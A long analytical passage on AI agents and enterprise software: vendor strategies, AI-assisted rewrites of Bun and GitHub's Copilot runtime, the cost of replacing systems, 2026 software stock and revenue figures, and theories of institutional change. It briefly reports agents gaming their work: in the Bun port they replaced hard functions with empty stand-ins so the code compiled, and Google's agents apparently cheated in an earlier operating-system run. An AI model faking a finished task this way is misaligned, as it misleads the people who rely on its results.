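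IDC sees vendors following two strategies. Some want to sell the agent that coordinates a customer's work. Others, including several makers of accounting and back-office systems, offer well-designed APIs and MCP servers and want to be the system that everybody's agents call. Salesforce is doing both. It built its own agent product, then opened its systems to outside agents, including ChatGPT. IDC thinks both strategies can work but warns that vendors who adapt to neither will "become infrastructure". However, a vendor that gives outside agents good access may become infrastructure anyway, as Windows did beneath the browser.

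### Which layers lasted

| Layer | What the owner did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scraping a firm's own mainframe | Little, since the firm owned both | Lasted for decades |
| RPA in office software | Mostly accepted it | Still in use |
| Diageo's tools on SAP | Claimed unpaid licence fees | The court required licences |
| Bidder's Edge on eBay | Blocked it and sued | Closed in 2001 |
| Bank aggregators in Europe | Admitted them, as the law required | Regulated access since 2019 |
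| Bank aggregators in the US | Mostly put up with them; JPMorgan then announced fees | Rule on fees under review in August 2026 |
| Perplexity's assistant on Amazon | Sued | Contract claims pending in September 2026 |
| Muse on Amazon | Blocked it | Shut out in September 2026 |

In many of these cases, the interests of the underlying system's owner mattered more than technical fragility. Terminal scrapers and RPA robots broke often, but firms kept repairing them because they were still cheaper than the alternatives. Owners accepted layers that automated a customer's typing without affecting what the customer paid them, but resisted layers that came between them and the people they served, as Bidder's Edge did with eBay's bidders and Muse does with Amazon's shoppers.

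Customers' bargaining power also mattered. A bank that locked out aggregators annoyed paying customers who could leave. Amazon apparently judges that shoppers will give up the agent sooner than the store, and it may be right while few people depend on agents. In Europe, a law kept the outside layer in place without relying on the system owners' goodwill. No American rule has yet done this for bank data or shopping.

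An agent that handles invoices for a firm is closer to the RPA robot than to Muse. The firm pays for the accounting system, the agent does work the firm's clerks used to do, and a vendor that shut the agent out would risk losing the customer. The vendor is more likely to charge for access, as SAP does for each document and JPMorgan wants to do for its customers' data. How much it can charge depends on what it would cost the firm to switch to another system.

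## Whether AI has made replacing old software cheap

For decades, the cost of programming alone discouraged most companies from replacing old software. In April 2000, the software writer Joel Spolsky called rewriting a program from scratch the worst strategic mistake a software company could make, citing the browser company Netscape as the example. In *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, Engineer's Codex (2026) argues that AI has overturned this advice, and lists Shopify, X and Discord among the companies that rewrote or began rewriting large products. Two other companies published what their rewrites cost.

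### Bun and the Copilot runtime

Bun is a tool for running JavaScript outside a web browser. Jarred Sumner first wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must free memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes and memory leaks. The Rust language's compiler rejects many such mistakes before the program can run. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to move Bun's 535,496 lines to Rust by hand, with no time for fixes or new features, and says the company would never have done it.

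Instead, Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude, Anthropic's model, how each Zig pattern should look in Rust. Agents translated three files as a trial before starting on all 1,448. One agent wrote each file and two others checked it for faults, with about 64 agents running at once. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, the translation took two days, but none of the new code would compile into a working program yet. The agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, then kept working on the code until it passed all of Bun's existing tests.

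The job took 11 days, and the computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or 31 cents a line. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was using his employer's unreleased model and had good reason to present it well. But Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has run on the Rust version since June 2026, and Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed the change.

GitHub's rewrite of its Copilot runtime, the program that manages its coding agent's sessions and tools, was larger. Stephen Toub, a Microsoft engineer, led the move from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Sumner had replaced everything at once, but InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) describes a gradual replacement through 128 pull requests, or proposed changes that project members review before accepting. GitHub kept releasing new versions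 throughout the 14.5 weeks. By Toub's estimate, the AI models cost about $120,000, or 15 cents a line, and the project took roughly three weeks of his own time. *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026) quotes his estimate that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

GitHub promoted the project as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. But Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, points out that Toub's teammates reviewed the work and built the connections through which other programs use the runtime. The $120,000 excludes their salaries, and no human read all the new code. The saving is still large. If the project would have taken ten engineers a year at $250,000 each, it would have cost $2.5 million, and the teammates' time would have to be worth a great deal to close the gap.

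### The old program as an answer key

Both jobs suited agents because the old program already defined the right output for any input. Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, not Zig, so Sumner could run the same ones on both versions. On Linux, there were 60,624 tests containing about 1.4 million checks. Similarly, Scott Chacon, a co-founder of GitHub, reports in *Grit* that agents rewrote Git, the program most developers use to track changes to their code, and that the new version passes the original's entire test suite.

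The tests mattered because the agents took shortcuts. When Sumner asked them to get every part of Bun to compile, they replaced some of the troublesome functions with empty stand-ins, which would have let the program compile but not work properly. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject such workarounds, and the tests would have exposed any they missed.

Tests cover only what somebody thought to check, and the Bun rewrite introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. In one, an unfinished placeholder cut the number of long file names Bun could keep in memory from 8.4 million to 270,272. No test used that many, but some customers' projects did, and Bun crashed. Engineer's Codex says that agents generally miss this kind of hidden behaviour.

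The strictest test of rebuilt software is whether it compiles into exactly the same machine instructions as the original. Hobbyists rebuild video games' source code to this standard, a practice called *matching decompilation*, and a computer can measure what percentage matches. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) quotes Encounter, the administrator of decomp.dev, a website that tracked these projects. According to Encounter, a moderately sized game used to take several active contributors years, but the work goes far faster with models such as GPT-6 Astra and people to guide them and review the code.

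Encounter announced the site's closure on October 15, 2026, because AI had "broken" the community side of the hobby. People were taking volunteers' half-finished projects, using AI to complete them and giving little back. Some also rushed out versions for other machines that barely worked. Nobody had compared those versions with the original piece by piece, because they only needed to run. Radar Digital's *AI game ports divide preservation communities* (2026) reports that the site has since disabled its public index but will keep the records of existing projects.

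In the same week, people published mostly working copies of Adobe's design programs and of Microsoft Office. Nadella's 2024 suggestion that an agent might one day generate all of Excel has started to look modest. The copies are in a legal grey area, and a firm that adopted one would have no vendor support when it failed. They still put pressure on the price of programs that people use as tools, where all the value is in the user's own files. An accounting system is harder to copy because its value lies largely in the records and rules that customers have entered.

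Neither Bun's users nor Copilot's had to move any data or learn anything new. In both cases the owner replaced a program's internals and kept its function, so these are examples of owners renewing old software more than of displacement. If GitHub can do this for $120,000, an accounting vendor with a thirty-year-old product probably can too, and it can spread the cost over all its customers, while a customer that builds its own ledger has to pay the full cost itself.

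### Writing new programs

It is harder to tell whether agents have succeeded when they have no old program to copy. In May 2026 Google (2026) announced that agents had built a working operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Google said the system had a file system and keyboard drivers and could run the game FreeDoom.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* that the $916.92 covers only the final run. In an earlier run the agents had apparently cheated, and Google added safeguards before trying again. The single prompt ran to many thousands of lines, and Google did not say how many attempts it took to write. Small operating systems are also a common undergraduate project with many public examples, and Google did not check whether the agents had copied one. Outsiders could not check for copying because Google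 released neither the code nor the logs.

The critics, including Narayanan, still credit Google with publishing its costs and accept that the run adds to the evidence that teams of agents can work for long periods without getting stuck. Their objection matters here because a firm replacing its accounting system cares about what the builders spent on specifying it and on failed attempts. An agent would also have no public examples of the firm's own approval rules to draw on.

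Software has to work on its first day and remain maintainable for years. One measure of maintainability is how often a project's maintainers accept an agent's changes. In May 2025, Microsoft began testing an agent on the millions of lines of central code in .NET, its platform for building software. According to daily.dev's summary, the agent had made 878 pull requests after ten months, and the team had merged 535. The reported success rate of 67.9% seems to leave out about 90 undecided requests. Success rates ranged from 84.7% for cleaning up and removing old code to 54.5% for making programs run faster. The overall rate rose from about 42% to 71% once the team had written proper instructions for setting up the project.

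These rates describe older models. Models have improved a great deal since, but recent scores are still far from perfect. In October 2026 Cognition, which sells a coding agent, launched FrontierCode 2.0, a test of whether maintainers would accept an AI's changes to their projects. In November Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest in Anthropic's comparison. The tasks differ from those at Microsoft, so the two figures don't show a decline.

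The .NET team also found that reviewing code had replaced writing it as the slowest step. About two-thirds of the lines the agent added were tests, and such tests can confirm whatever the code does, right or wrong. This is mostly harmless in a port, where the old program's behaviour is the standard. But if the agent misunderstood a new approval rule, its code would be wrong and its tests would pass anyway, so a firm still needs someone who knows what the rule should be.

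### Rules that nobody wrote down

Old business systems often have neither good tests nor anyone who can explain how they work. Suppose that since 1998 the accounting system has let one electricity supplier's invoices over $10,000 through without the usual approval. An agent can find that exception in the code within seconds and reproduce it exactly, but the code doesn't show whether the exception belongs to a contract that ended in 2003, or whether the auditors know about it. Somebody at the firm has to decide whether to keep it, and the person who asked for it may have retired.

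COBOL programs, the subject of the Anthropic announcement that drove down IBM's shares in February 2026, are the extreme case. Models read old code well. In 2025 the bank Morgan Stanley said that a tool it had built on OpenAI's models had processed nine million lines of old code and saved its developers 280,000 hours, a little under two minutes a line. The tool described the code in plain English so that people could write replacements. That removes a real obstacle, but the hours are the bank's own estimate, and turning a description into a working replacement still takes a lot of work.

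Vendors supply most of the other figures on AI and COBOL. Independent measurements of a whole migration, including the errors that surfaced afterwards, are scarce. The closest evidence is from ports such as Bun's, which had much better tests than a typical payroll system.

A Microsoft job advertisement set a goal of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, the software engineering researcher Arie van Deursen called it dangerously naive to suggest that AI would let a few engineers modernise a system of several million lines in months, and worried that board members in government and finance would be eager to believe it. Sumner's port beat the advertised pace, at nearly 1.5 million lines a month. Van Deursen's warning therefore looks out of date for well-tested programs, but the organisations he had in mind mostly run programs that are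 not well tested.

Engineers can test a replacement for an old system by recording real transactions, running them through both programs and comparing the results. Agents make this cheap. If a new payroll program matches the old one's payments to 40,000 people for a year, the firm has good reason to trust it. The comparison doesn't test situations that did not arise that year, such as a change in tax law or an employee dying between two pay dates.

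### Data, customers and regulators

A replacement can also fail even when the records move correctly. TSB, a British bank, rented its computer systems from Lloyds, its former owner. In April 2018 it moved its 5.2 million customers to a platform from its new Spanish parent, Sabadell. The data arrived correctly, but the platform began failing at once, and many customers could not get into their accounts. TSB did not return to normal until December. A review by the law firm Slaughter and May found that the bank had run some tests on only one of its two data centres.

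The failure cost TSB about £330 million in 2018 alone, including the cost of staff to handle complaints and of fraud against its customers. British regulators fined it another £48.65 million in 2022, mainly for managing the risks of the move badly. Agents might have helped by testing more thoroughly. But the decisions that went wrong were about when the bank was ready and how far to trust its suppliers, and the same people would have made them even if the programming had been faster.

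Updating even a blogging program involves more than converting its code. Downie spent years helping to move DasBlog, which had about 40,000 lines of C# code, to a newer version of Microsoft's web tools. Users expected their settings, themes and news feeds to carry over, and their passwords and links to old pages to keep working.

In a large company, data may be spread across departments that don't want to share it. A supplier can find it easier to win a contract worth millions than to get permission to read the data the contract depends on. Security policies sometimes contradict one another, and some managers fear that a shared database will make their own results look bad. Palantir, which described itself in 2016 and 2017 as a data-integration company, devoted at least a third of its staff to work at customers' sites. Much of their work there was negotiation. They won over executives and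 front-line staff, who then pressured the managers in between.

Once engineers have the data, they have to work out what it means. Two identical columns in a factory's records may be one sensor's readings stored twice, in which case the engineers can delete one. Or they may come from two sensors that agreed only because a particular setting was off that day. The engineers can't tell which from the table alone, so someone has to ask the person who runs the machine. Much industrial data isn't even in a table. One large aerospace manufacturer kept its aircraft quality tests as scans of handwritten forms.

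Today's models read scanned forms well, so the last problem is much smaller than it was. An agent can also draft the question about the sensors and send it to the right engineer, but it still has to wait for an answer, and it can't grant itself access to another department's records.

### The arithmetic of a $100 million replacement

An invented example shows why cheap code has a limited effect on the total. Suppose that replacing a large company's main business system costs $100 million and that programming accounts for 20% of it. If AI cuts the cost of programming by 95%, the $20 million becomes $1 million, and the other $80 million stays the same. The total falls to $81 million. In general,

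new total = old total × (1 − programming's share × the fall in programming's cost)

which here is 100 × (1 − 0.20 × 0.95) = 81. Free programming would bring the total down only to $80 million. The result depends heavily on the share. If programming made up a third of the bill, the most that budgets from the mainframe era suggest, the same 95% cut would leave about $68 million. GitHub's project was at the other extreme, since programming was nearly all there was to do.

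Whether agents can cut the other $80 million matters more. The table splits that sum into plausible parts, again with invented figures, on the assumption that agents are useful in all of them.

| Part of the project | Before | With agents | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | $20m | $1m | Reviewing the code |
| Finding, cleaning and moving data | $20m | $8m | Getting access and deciding what fields mean |
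| Testing and running both systems | $25m | $15m | Paying for two systems; waiting for rare cases to occur |
| Training staff and changing procedures | $20m | $15m | Agreeing on new jobs and responsibilities |
| Contracts, audits and regulators | $15m | $14m | Other organisations' time |
| Total | $100m | $53m | |

On these assumptions, the total cost falls by almost half, to $53 million. Programming accounts for $19 million of the saving and the other work for $28 million, so a company that bought agents only to write code would miss most of the benefit. A firm still wouldn't spend $53 million just because an old system is ugly. Much of that money would go to the *co-invention* that slowed the move away from mainframes.

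Training costs could fall further if agents already do most of the typing in the old accounting system, because agents need so little retraining. Adding agents to the old software would then make it cheaper to replace later. The cost of running both systems depends on how long the firm chooses to compare them. A bank worried about a failure like TSB's may well spend part of its savings on a longer trial.

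The cost of replacement also includes the risk of failure. If the replacement has a 5% chance of going wrong in a way that costs $300 million, the expected cost rises by $15 million, which is fifteen times what programming now costs. Agents could reduce the risk through better testing, or increase it by making a board willing to try something it would once have ruled out.

A new firm avoids most of the costs in the table, so programming makes up much more of its software spending. If a newcomer's system would have cost $6 million, including $5 million for programming, the same 95% cut brings the total to $1.25 million. That is a 79% reduction, compared with 47% for the established firm even if agents help with everything. Cheap code therefore encourages bypass more than it encourages an established firm to retire its ledger.

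## What software buyers and sellers did in 2026

Share prices, vendors' revenue and the systems customers switch off are separate measures that can change years apart. Suppose a firm decides in March 2026 to drop its accounting software, but its contract runs to the end of 2028. Investors who hear of enough such decisions may sell the vendor's shares that week. The vendor keeps collecting the subscription for almost three more years, even if the firm stops using the software after one. Investors may also sell because they mistakenly expect such decisions.

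### Share prices

Investors were nervous before the February selloff. On January 28 ServiceNow, whose software runs companies' IT help desks and other internal services, forecast higher sales than analysts expected, but Bloomberg's *ServiceNow Strong Results Overshadowed by AI Disruption Fear* (2026) reported that the forecast did not calm them. Days later Anthropic released plug-ins for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, including the legal tool that set off the selloff and prompted Jensen Huang's defence of existing tools.

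The fall lasted into spring. By April 10 an index of 153 listed business-software companies had lost 23.8% since January, according to *2026企业软件AI发展趋势报告* (2026), the Chinese technology site 钛媒体's summary of an industry study. By November 10 the index had risen 25.0% from its low, which left it about 5% below its January level. The index weights every company equally, so gains at many small vendors can hide a large vendor's losses. By November 20 ServiceNow's shares had lost 42.8% since January, according to AktienCheck's *Salesforce Aktie* (2026).

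Much of that loss came after ServiceNow's October results. AktienCheck puts the fall at 19%, and 钛媒体's *ServiceNow绩后重挫超24%，拖累美股AI应用软件股下跌* puts it at more than 24%. The company had forecast that revenue under contract for the next 12 months would grow by 18.5%, down from 20.5%. A two-point slowdown alone does not justify a fall of that size, so investors presumably took the forecast as the first sign of something larger.

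On November 17 Salesforce's shares fell 9.45%, although the company had announced no new results. ServiceNow lost 6.6%, and a fund that tracks software shares lost 3.3%. Observers gave AktienCheck two explanations besides the general fear of agents. The first was that a run of outages at well-known organisations had made investors worry that software companies were exposed to misuse of AI. The second was that fund managers were selling software shares to make room for Anthropic's stock-market listing. They could have had that reason to sell even if they expected every Salesforce customer to renew.

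At the start of 2026, investors expected AI to hurt security software, but by the end of the year they saw the same products as something firms need before they can use AI, an analyst told MarketWatch's *Salesforce earnings will give a status check* (2026). Mainframe makers' shares collapsed in the early 1990s, long before most customers had moved off mainframes, so the share price falls of 2026 are evidence of investors' fears and little more.

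### Revenue and contracts

Revenue held up much better. On December 2 Salesforce reported record quarterly revenue of $11.63 billion, up 13% from a year earlier. Its shares still fell more than 10% in late trading because it forecast growth of only 8% to 10% for the next quarter (Wheatley, 2026, *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*).

An acquisition explains much of this apparent slowdown. Informatica, a data-management company, contributed $470 million of the quarter's revenue, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026). Salesforce had only just completed that purchase when it reported the year-earlier quarter's revenue of $10.26 billion, according to Constellation Research's *Salesforce delivers strong Q3 as Agentforce, Data 360 surge* (2025). Without Informatica, revenue would have been $11.16 billion,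 up about 9%, the same growth rate as a year before. In the next quarter, both years' figures will include Informatica for most of the period, so the headline growth rate would drop even if customers changed nothing.

Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, grew its subscription revenue 12.8%. It forecast 10% growth for the following quarter, and its shares fell more than 7% in late trading (Riley, 2026, *Workday shares fall as soft subscription forecast overshadows third-quarter beat*). ServiceNow's subscription revenue rose 21%, according to *ServiceNow(NOW.US)Q3电话会* (智通财经, 2026), a Chinese account of its results and investor call.

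Current revenue mostly reflects contracts signed earlier. Vendors also publish how much contracted revenue they have not yet earned, both in total and for the next 12 months. Subtracting the 12-month figure from the total gives the revenue customers have committed to for later years. The Salesforce totals come from its filing, as reported in 东方财富网's *赛富时：2027财年第三财季营收116亿美元同比增13%* (2026).

| Growth from a year earlier | Salesforce | ServiceNow | Workday |
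|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription revenue in the quarter | 14% | 21% | 12.8% |
| Revenue under contract, next 12 months | 14% | 20.5% | 12.3% |
| Revenue under contract, later years (calculated) | about 6% | about 23% | about 3% |

The bottom row comes closest of anything in the accounts to showing what customers expect. If many customers suspected that agents would make Workday unnecessary by 2029, they would sign for one year instead of three, and commitments for later years would grow slowly while revenue still looked healthy. Workday's figures fit that explanation, but they could also reflect the timing of renewals, because the committed amount falls as existing contracts run down and jumps when large customers renew early. Ehsan (2026), in *Workday's AI Sales Tripled and Workday Stock Still Fell 7%*, suggests that a remark by Workday's finance chief about early renewals may explain the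 fall in its share price.

Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, told analysts that the company had lengthened contracts of every type. The table seems at odds with that, since longer contracts should make commitments for later years grow fastest. ServiceNow's customers are also signing longer contracts, and its figures do show this pattern, though the companies it bought in 2026 contributed to its growth.

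Because a three-year contract signed in the autumn of 2026 runs until the autumn of 2029, the 2026 results are a fair guide to large vendors' earnings in 2027 but a weaker guide to 2029. By 2031 nearly every customer will have had at least one chance to leave, and agents will be much better than they are today.

### Renewals, seats and charges for use

ServiceNow kept 98% of the business that came up for renewal in the quarter. The rate was also 98% a year earlier, excluding the closure of a large federal agency, according to ServiceNow (2025). If that rate held for five years and every contract came up for renewal annually, about 90% of the original business would remain (0.98 to the power of 5). Contracts usually run longer than a year, so the loss would be smaller. The rate had not begun to fall by the autumn of 2026, though people who expect displacement would reply that it will.

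ServiceNow's renewal rate doesn't measure changes in seats, because the company calculates it from the customers it loses and leaves out changes in price or in the number of users. A firm that cut its clerks' accounts from 40 to six when it renewed would count as fully retained. Benioff called Salesforce's seats "durable" but didn't give the figure an investor would want. Revenue can keep growing while seats shrink if the seller raises prices or sells extra products.

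Vendors are preparing to depend less on charging per seat. The study that 钛媒体 summarises covered 186 software groups and found clear evidence of how 61 of them charge for AI. Only 13 used a plain subscription. Another 22 mixed subscriptions with other charges, 20 charged by use or sold credits, and six charged by results or took a share of them. ServiceNow told investors that it was moving further towards charging by use, and its new help-desk product, Flow, has charged that way from the start.

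Charging for use instead of by seat will make revenue a better measure of customers' behaviour. A customer who stops using a program under a seat contract pays the same until the contract ends, whereas usage charges fall in the month the work moves elsewhere. For now, usage charges are small beside subscriptions. Workday's AI products brought in nearly $150 million of new annual contract value in the quarter, more than three times as much as a year earlier, but only about 1.5% of the subscription revenue it expects for the full year.

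Salesforce said its agents and AI features handled 7.2 billion tasks in the quarter, up from 4 billion in an earlier period on a recalculated basis (EconoTimes, *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3*, 2026). A task could be anything from summarizing an e-mail to fully resolving a complaint, and the total does not measure how many tasks replaced work that people did on Salesforce's screens.

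### What customers cut and what they built

Surveys of buyers are more direct evidence, although their sponsors usually have a stake. In March 2026 the investment bank Jefferies asked chief information officers which existing spending they would probably cut heavily to pay for AI. According to 钛媒体, 71% named IT services and the consultants who install and adapt software, 12% named back-office applications, and nobody named security software. These answers fit the costs of a large replacement project, where agents save money on building and testing while the records stay. But the answers describe plans, not actual cuts, and officers thinking of retiring a ledger in 2029 would not have listed it.

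Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic and in many AI start-ups, traced the sources of AI spending. Of every $100 in new spending, $55 was added to budgets and $22 came out of existing software budgets. Of that $22, $13 went to AI upgrades from the customer's existing vendor and $9 went to start-ups. Menlo would profit if start-ups were taking more from the old vendors, which makes the low $9 figure easier to believe.

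Adoption also varied by department. BetterCloud, which sells tools for managing software subscriptions, found that 84% of IT departments were testing or using autonomous agents, compared with 17% of finance and purchasing departments and 10% of legal departments. Legal departments had the lowest rate in the survey, even though a legal plug-in had set off the February selloff.

In a survey of sales teams by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, 88% of respondents had not reduced their use of customer-management software such as Salesforce over the year to mid-2026, despite worries that salespeople with AI assistants would stop opening it. AI did most or all of the customer research for 56%, but fewer than 20% relied mainly on AI to maintain customer records or forecast sales. The assistants seem to have made the software more useful by filling in notes that salespeople used to skip, though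 the survey did not test that explanation.

In a Retool survey published in early 2026, 35% of 817 respondents said their teams had already replaced at least one purchased tool with one they built themselves. The share among firms in general is probably much lower, because Retool sells a platform for building such tools and surveyed people who build software at work. The replaced tools could also be as small as a booking form or a dashboard, and a firm can replace several of those without changing its accounting software.

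Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known example of a firm giving up a major system. In August 2024 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told investors that Klarna had shut down Salesforce and would soon shut down Workday. Many people concluded that AI had replaced both. Siemiatkowski corrected them on X in March 2025, explaining that Klarna had collected data scattered across many programs into its own database, using software from Neo4j, and that its staff had written new screens with the help of AI coding tools. Klarna had not put its customer records into a language model.

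Klarna retired a purchased system and took over its rules, which is displacement. But it had to build an ordinary database with ordinary code around it, and it is a technology company with many engineers. Siemiatkowski doubted that most companies would do the same. He thought it more likely that a few software vendors would, and would sell the result to everyone else. Klarna also reportedly moved its staff records from Workday to Deel, another vendor that rents out its software, which it could have done without AI.

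ServiceNow's chief executive, Bill McDermott, told investors that its customers were removing older customer-management systems instead of adding to them. These customers are switching to ServiceNow's product, so they still rent a system of record from a large software company.

### Salesforce inside other companies' assistants

On the day of its December results, Salesforce introduced ChatGPTforce, a plug-in that connects its customer records to ChatGPT. A salesperson can ask ChatGPT aloud to prepare for a meeting or to mark a deal as won in Salesforce. The plug-in also works with Dots, OpenAI's personal agents. Wheatley notes that Salesforce had already released similar connections for Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude. Desiree Motamedi, who runs product marketing at Salesforce, said the permissions, workflows and controls a company has set up carry over.

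Salesforce is layering other companies' agents on top of its own software. A salesperson might not open Salesforce for weeks while their employer keeps paying for it. ServiceNow released its own ChatGPT plug-in in October, and Workday announced a partnership to connect Claude to its personnel and finance data. Investors had sold shares in all three vendors for fear of agents, and all three were now letting those agents work with their software on terms the vendors set.

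Salesforce expected to pay Anthropic about $300 million in 2026 to use its models, according to 钛媒体, and it owns part of Anthropic. It is also developing its own model, partly to avoid depending on a supplier that wants the same customers. If salespeople come to see ChatGPT or Claude as their main work tool, Salesforce could lose bargaining power even if it keeps every record, as Microsoft did with Windows once programs ran in the browser.

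Start-ups are competing for the work done on top of record-keeping systems. Sierra, which sells customer-service agents, doubled its annualised revenue from $200 million to more than $400 million between May and October 2026. Salesforce has responded partly by buying such companies. It completed a $3.6 billion purchase of the customer-service start-up Fin during the quarter and agreed to pay $2.7 billion for another, Cresta. Through such purchases, a challenger that might have displaced an incumbent can instead become one of its products and add to its revenue.

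钛媒体 also lists Rillet and Campfire, two fast-growing start-ups that sell accounting ledgers designed around AI. They compete to be a company's system of record, and young companies, which have no old ledger to move, are their easiest customers. A company founded in 2026 that chooses Campfire never appears in an established vendor's renewal rate or seat count. Even if it grows to a thousand employees by 2031, established vendors will see only that they signed fewer new customers than they expected.

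## Firms, professions and public institutions

Unlike a company that starts out with an AI-built ledger, established organisations have existing systems to adapt. The two forecasts disagree about whether these organisations can absorb agents before newcomers take their work. Political scientists have studied a similar problem in pension schemes, parliaments and welfare offices, which often change a great deal without being abolished.

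### Four ways an institution can change

In their *Introduction* (2005) to a book on rich democracies, Streeck and Thelen criticized scholars for understating how much institutions were changing, or for treating every change as a minor adjustment that kept the old system going. Mahoney and Thelen (2010), in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, sorted institutional changes into four kinds by what happens to the rules.

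*Displacement* replaces old rules with new ones. It can happen suddenly, as in a revolution, or slowly, as people defect to a competing institution. *Layering* adds new rules on top of or beside the old ones. In *drift*, the rules stay the same but their effect changes, because conditions have changed and nobody has updated the rules. For example, Japan's ruling party neglected to move parliamentary seats to the cities as people moved there, so a rural vote came to count for more. In *conversion*, the rules also stay, but the people who apply them use them for a new purpose. The YMCA, for example, went from a mainly religious mission to a general community organisation.

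These terms describe rules, whereas earlier sections used "layering" and "displacement" to describe whole systems. A firm could layer an agent on its accounting software while its approval rule drifted, because a manager who used to approve five invoices a day now had 200.

| Kind of change | What happens to the old rules | AI case |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | People leave them for something else | Programmers ask chatbots instead of posting on Stack Overflow |
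| Layering | They stay, with new ones added | England licenses an AI law firm; Utah lets software renew prescriptions |
| Drift | They stay, but their effect changes | AI multiplies the papers sent to an open archive |
| Conversion | They stay, but serve a new purpose | Michigan's fraud penalties fall on honest claimants |

Mahoney and Thelen predict the kind of change from how easily defenders of the old rules can block reform and how much freedom people have in interpreting and enforcing those rules. When defenders are strong enough to block reform, exact rules favour layering and vague rules favour drift. When defenders are weak, exact rules favour displacement and vague rules favour conversion. Law and medicine have strong defenders and fairly exact rules about who may practise, so the theory predicts layering there. Displacement is more likely for a website, because it cannot stop its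 users from leaving.

Layering can also be an early stage of displacement. Conservatives in Europe could not dismantle public pensions, so they added voluntary private ones beside them and hoped the balance would gradually shift.

### Start-ups built around AI

*AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) compared start-ups built around AI with others from the same industry and cohort. The AI-native firms had 25% fewer staff and half a level less hierarchy. Engineers made up a 13% larger share of their workforce, while the shares of managers and entry-level workers were each about 15% smaller. Investors valued the two groups about equally, so the AI-native firms were worth more per employee.

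The 25% figure comes from nearly 2,900 companies that went through Y Combinator's programme between 2020 and 2024. HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?* reports a gap of only 12% in a broader sample of venture-backed companies. The raw averages in the Y Combinator group were 13 and 42 employees, a gap of 69%, so most of the raw gap came from differences in industry and cohort.

According to Antoine Buteau's *The Rise of the AI-Native Firm*, a summary of the study, 990 of the Y Combinator companies counted as AI firms because they had tagged themselves that way, which some may have done for marketing. The staff counts date from January 2025, before agents could do much office work alone, so the gap may be wider now. The valuations reflect what investors expected, not what the companies produced. Founders who prefer small teams may also be more likely to build AI products,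 in which case AI would not have caused the whole difference.

Kim and Koning separate AI that employees use in their work from AI inside the product a company sells. The AI start-ups' job advertisements mentioned tools such as GitHub Copilot 2.6 times as often as other firms' did, but this did not predict a smaller staff. Having AI inside the product predicted about ten fewer employees per company. At FazeShift, which automates the collection of customers' payments, ten people run a service for which an ordinary vendor would typically need many more. An established firm that gives its clerks a chatbot is therefore making the kind of change that was not associated with smaller teams. But FazeShift sells to other companies, so it threatens rival vendors and clerks' jobs more than the firms it serves.

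UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI is changing how startups scale* reports research finding that more start-ups formed but each needed fewer workers, so total employment at start-ups did not change. Venture investors whose portfolios were concentrated in the most affected industries made about 8% more investments, and their first rounds were about 12% smaller. If these trends continue, established firms will face more newcomers trying to bypass them.

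### What happens when firms learn to reorganise

In an experiment with 515 start-ups, Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Koning tested whether help with co-invention improves a firm's results. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, reports that every company received technical training, access to leading models and credits to pay for them. A randomly chosen group also studied cases of AI-native companies that had rebuilt their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general business practice.

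The companies that studied the cases found 44% more uses for AI than the other companies and were 18% more likely to win paying customers. They earned 1.9 times as much revenue, although they sought 39.5% less outside capital. The researchers assigned the cases at random, so this is stronger evidence than a comparison of firms that chose to reorganise with firms that did not.

Some companies started with almost no revenue, and one went from zero to $40,000 during the ten-week programme. The gains were concentrated among the most successful companies, so the typical company gained less than the average. The experiment offers little guidance for an insurer with 20,000 employees, which could need years to act on the same cases, even if its staff read them in an afternoon.

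### When old firms fall behind

Old firms adopt new technology, often more successfully than new ones. Crouzet, He and colleagues (2025), in *Why Don't Old Firms Do New Things?*, collected 10,876 twentieth-century inventions from Wikipedia and had a language model judge what kind of firm had been most successful in bringing each to market. Firms at least ten years old were the most successful with a share of these inventions roughly comparable to their 80% share of employment. DuPont was more than a century old when it introduced nylon, and Apple was 31 when it released the iPhone. New firms did better with cars, aircraft, semiconductors and software.

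Crouzet and colleagues attribute the difference to the working habits a technology requires. In their model, managers of a new line of business have to work through the rules the old business has accumulated and justify each departure from them. For example, an established firm that wants its agent to immediately pay any invoice matching the order and the delivery would have to reopen its $10,000 approval limit, its rule that a second person checks new suppliers, and perhaps an agreement with its auditor. A new firm has none of these to reopen. Consistent with the model's assumption about older firms, their employees mention rules and excessive meetings more often in online reviews of their employers.

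To test the model, the economists compared the text of patents with descriptions of the tasks in each occupation. They used this to predict which jobs new technology would expand or shrink in an industry, and so how much the industry's typical working style would change, for example from preventing errors to being flexible. Young firms outgrew old ones by more when the predicted change was larger. The number of patents made no significant difference. An increase of one standard deviation in the predicted change went with about 35% more venture investment in the industry. These are correlations from data that begin in 2003, so they mostly describe technologies older than generative AI.

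On this evidence, established firms should cope well with an agent that drafts invoices but struggle to become companies with many engineers and few clerks or managers. The paper also quotes Satya Nadella as saying that most companies fail when a new technology also challenges their business model. Software vendors that have relied on per-seat pricing face this problem as they move to charging for use.

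### A law firm and a prescription service

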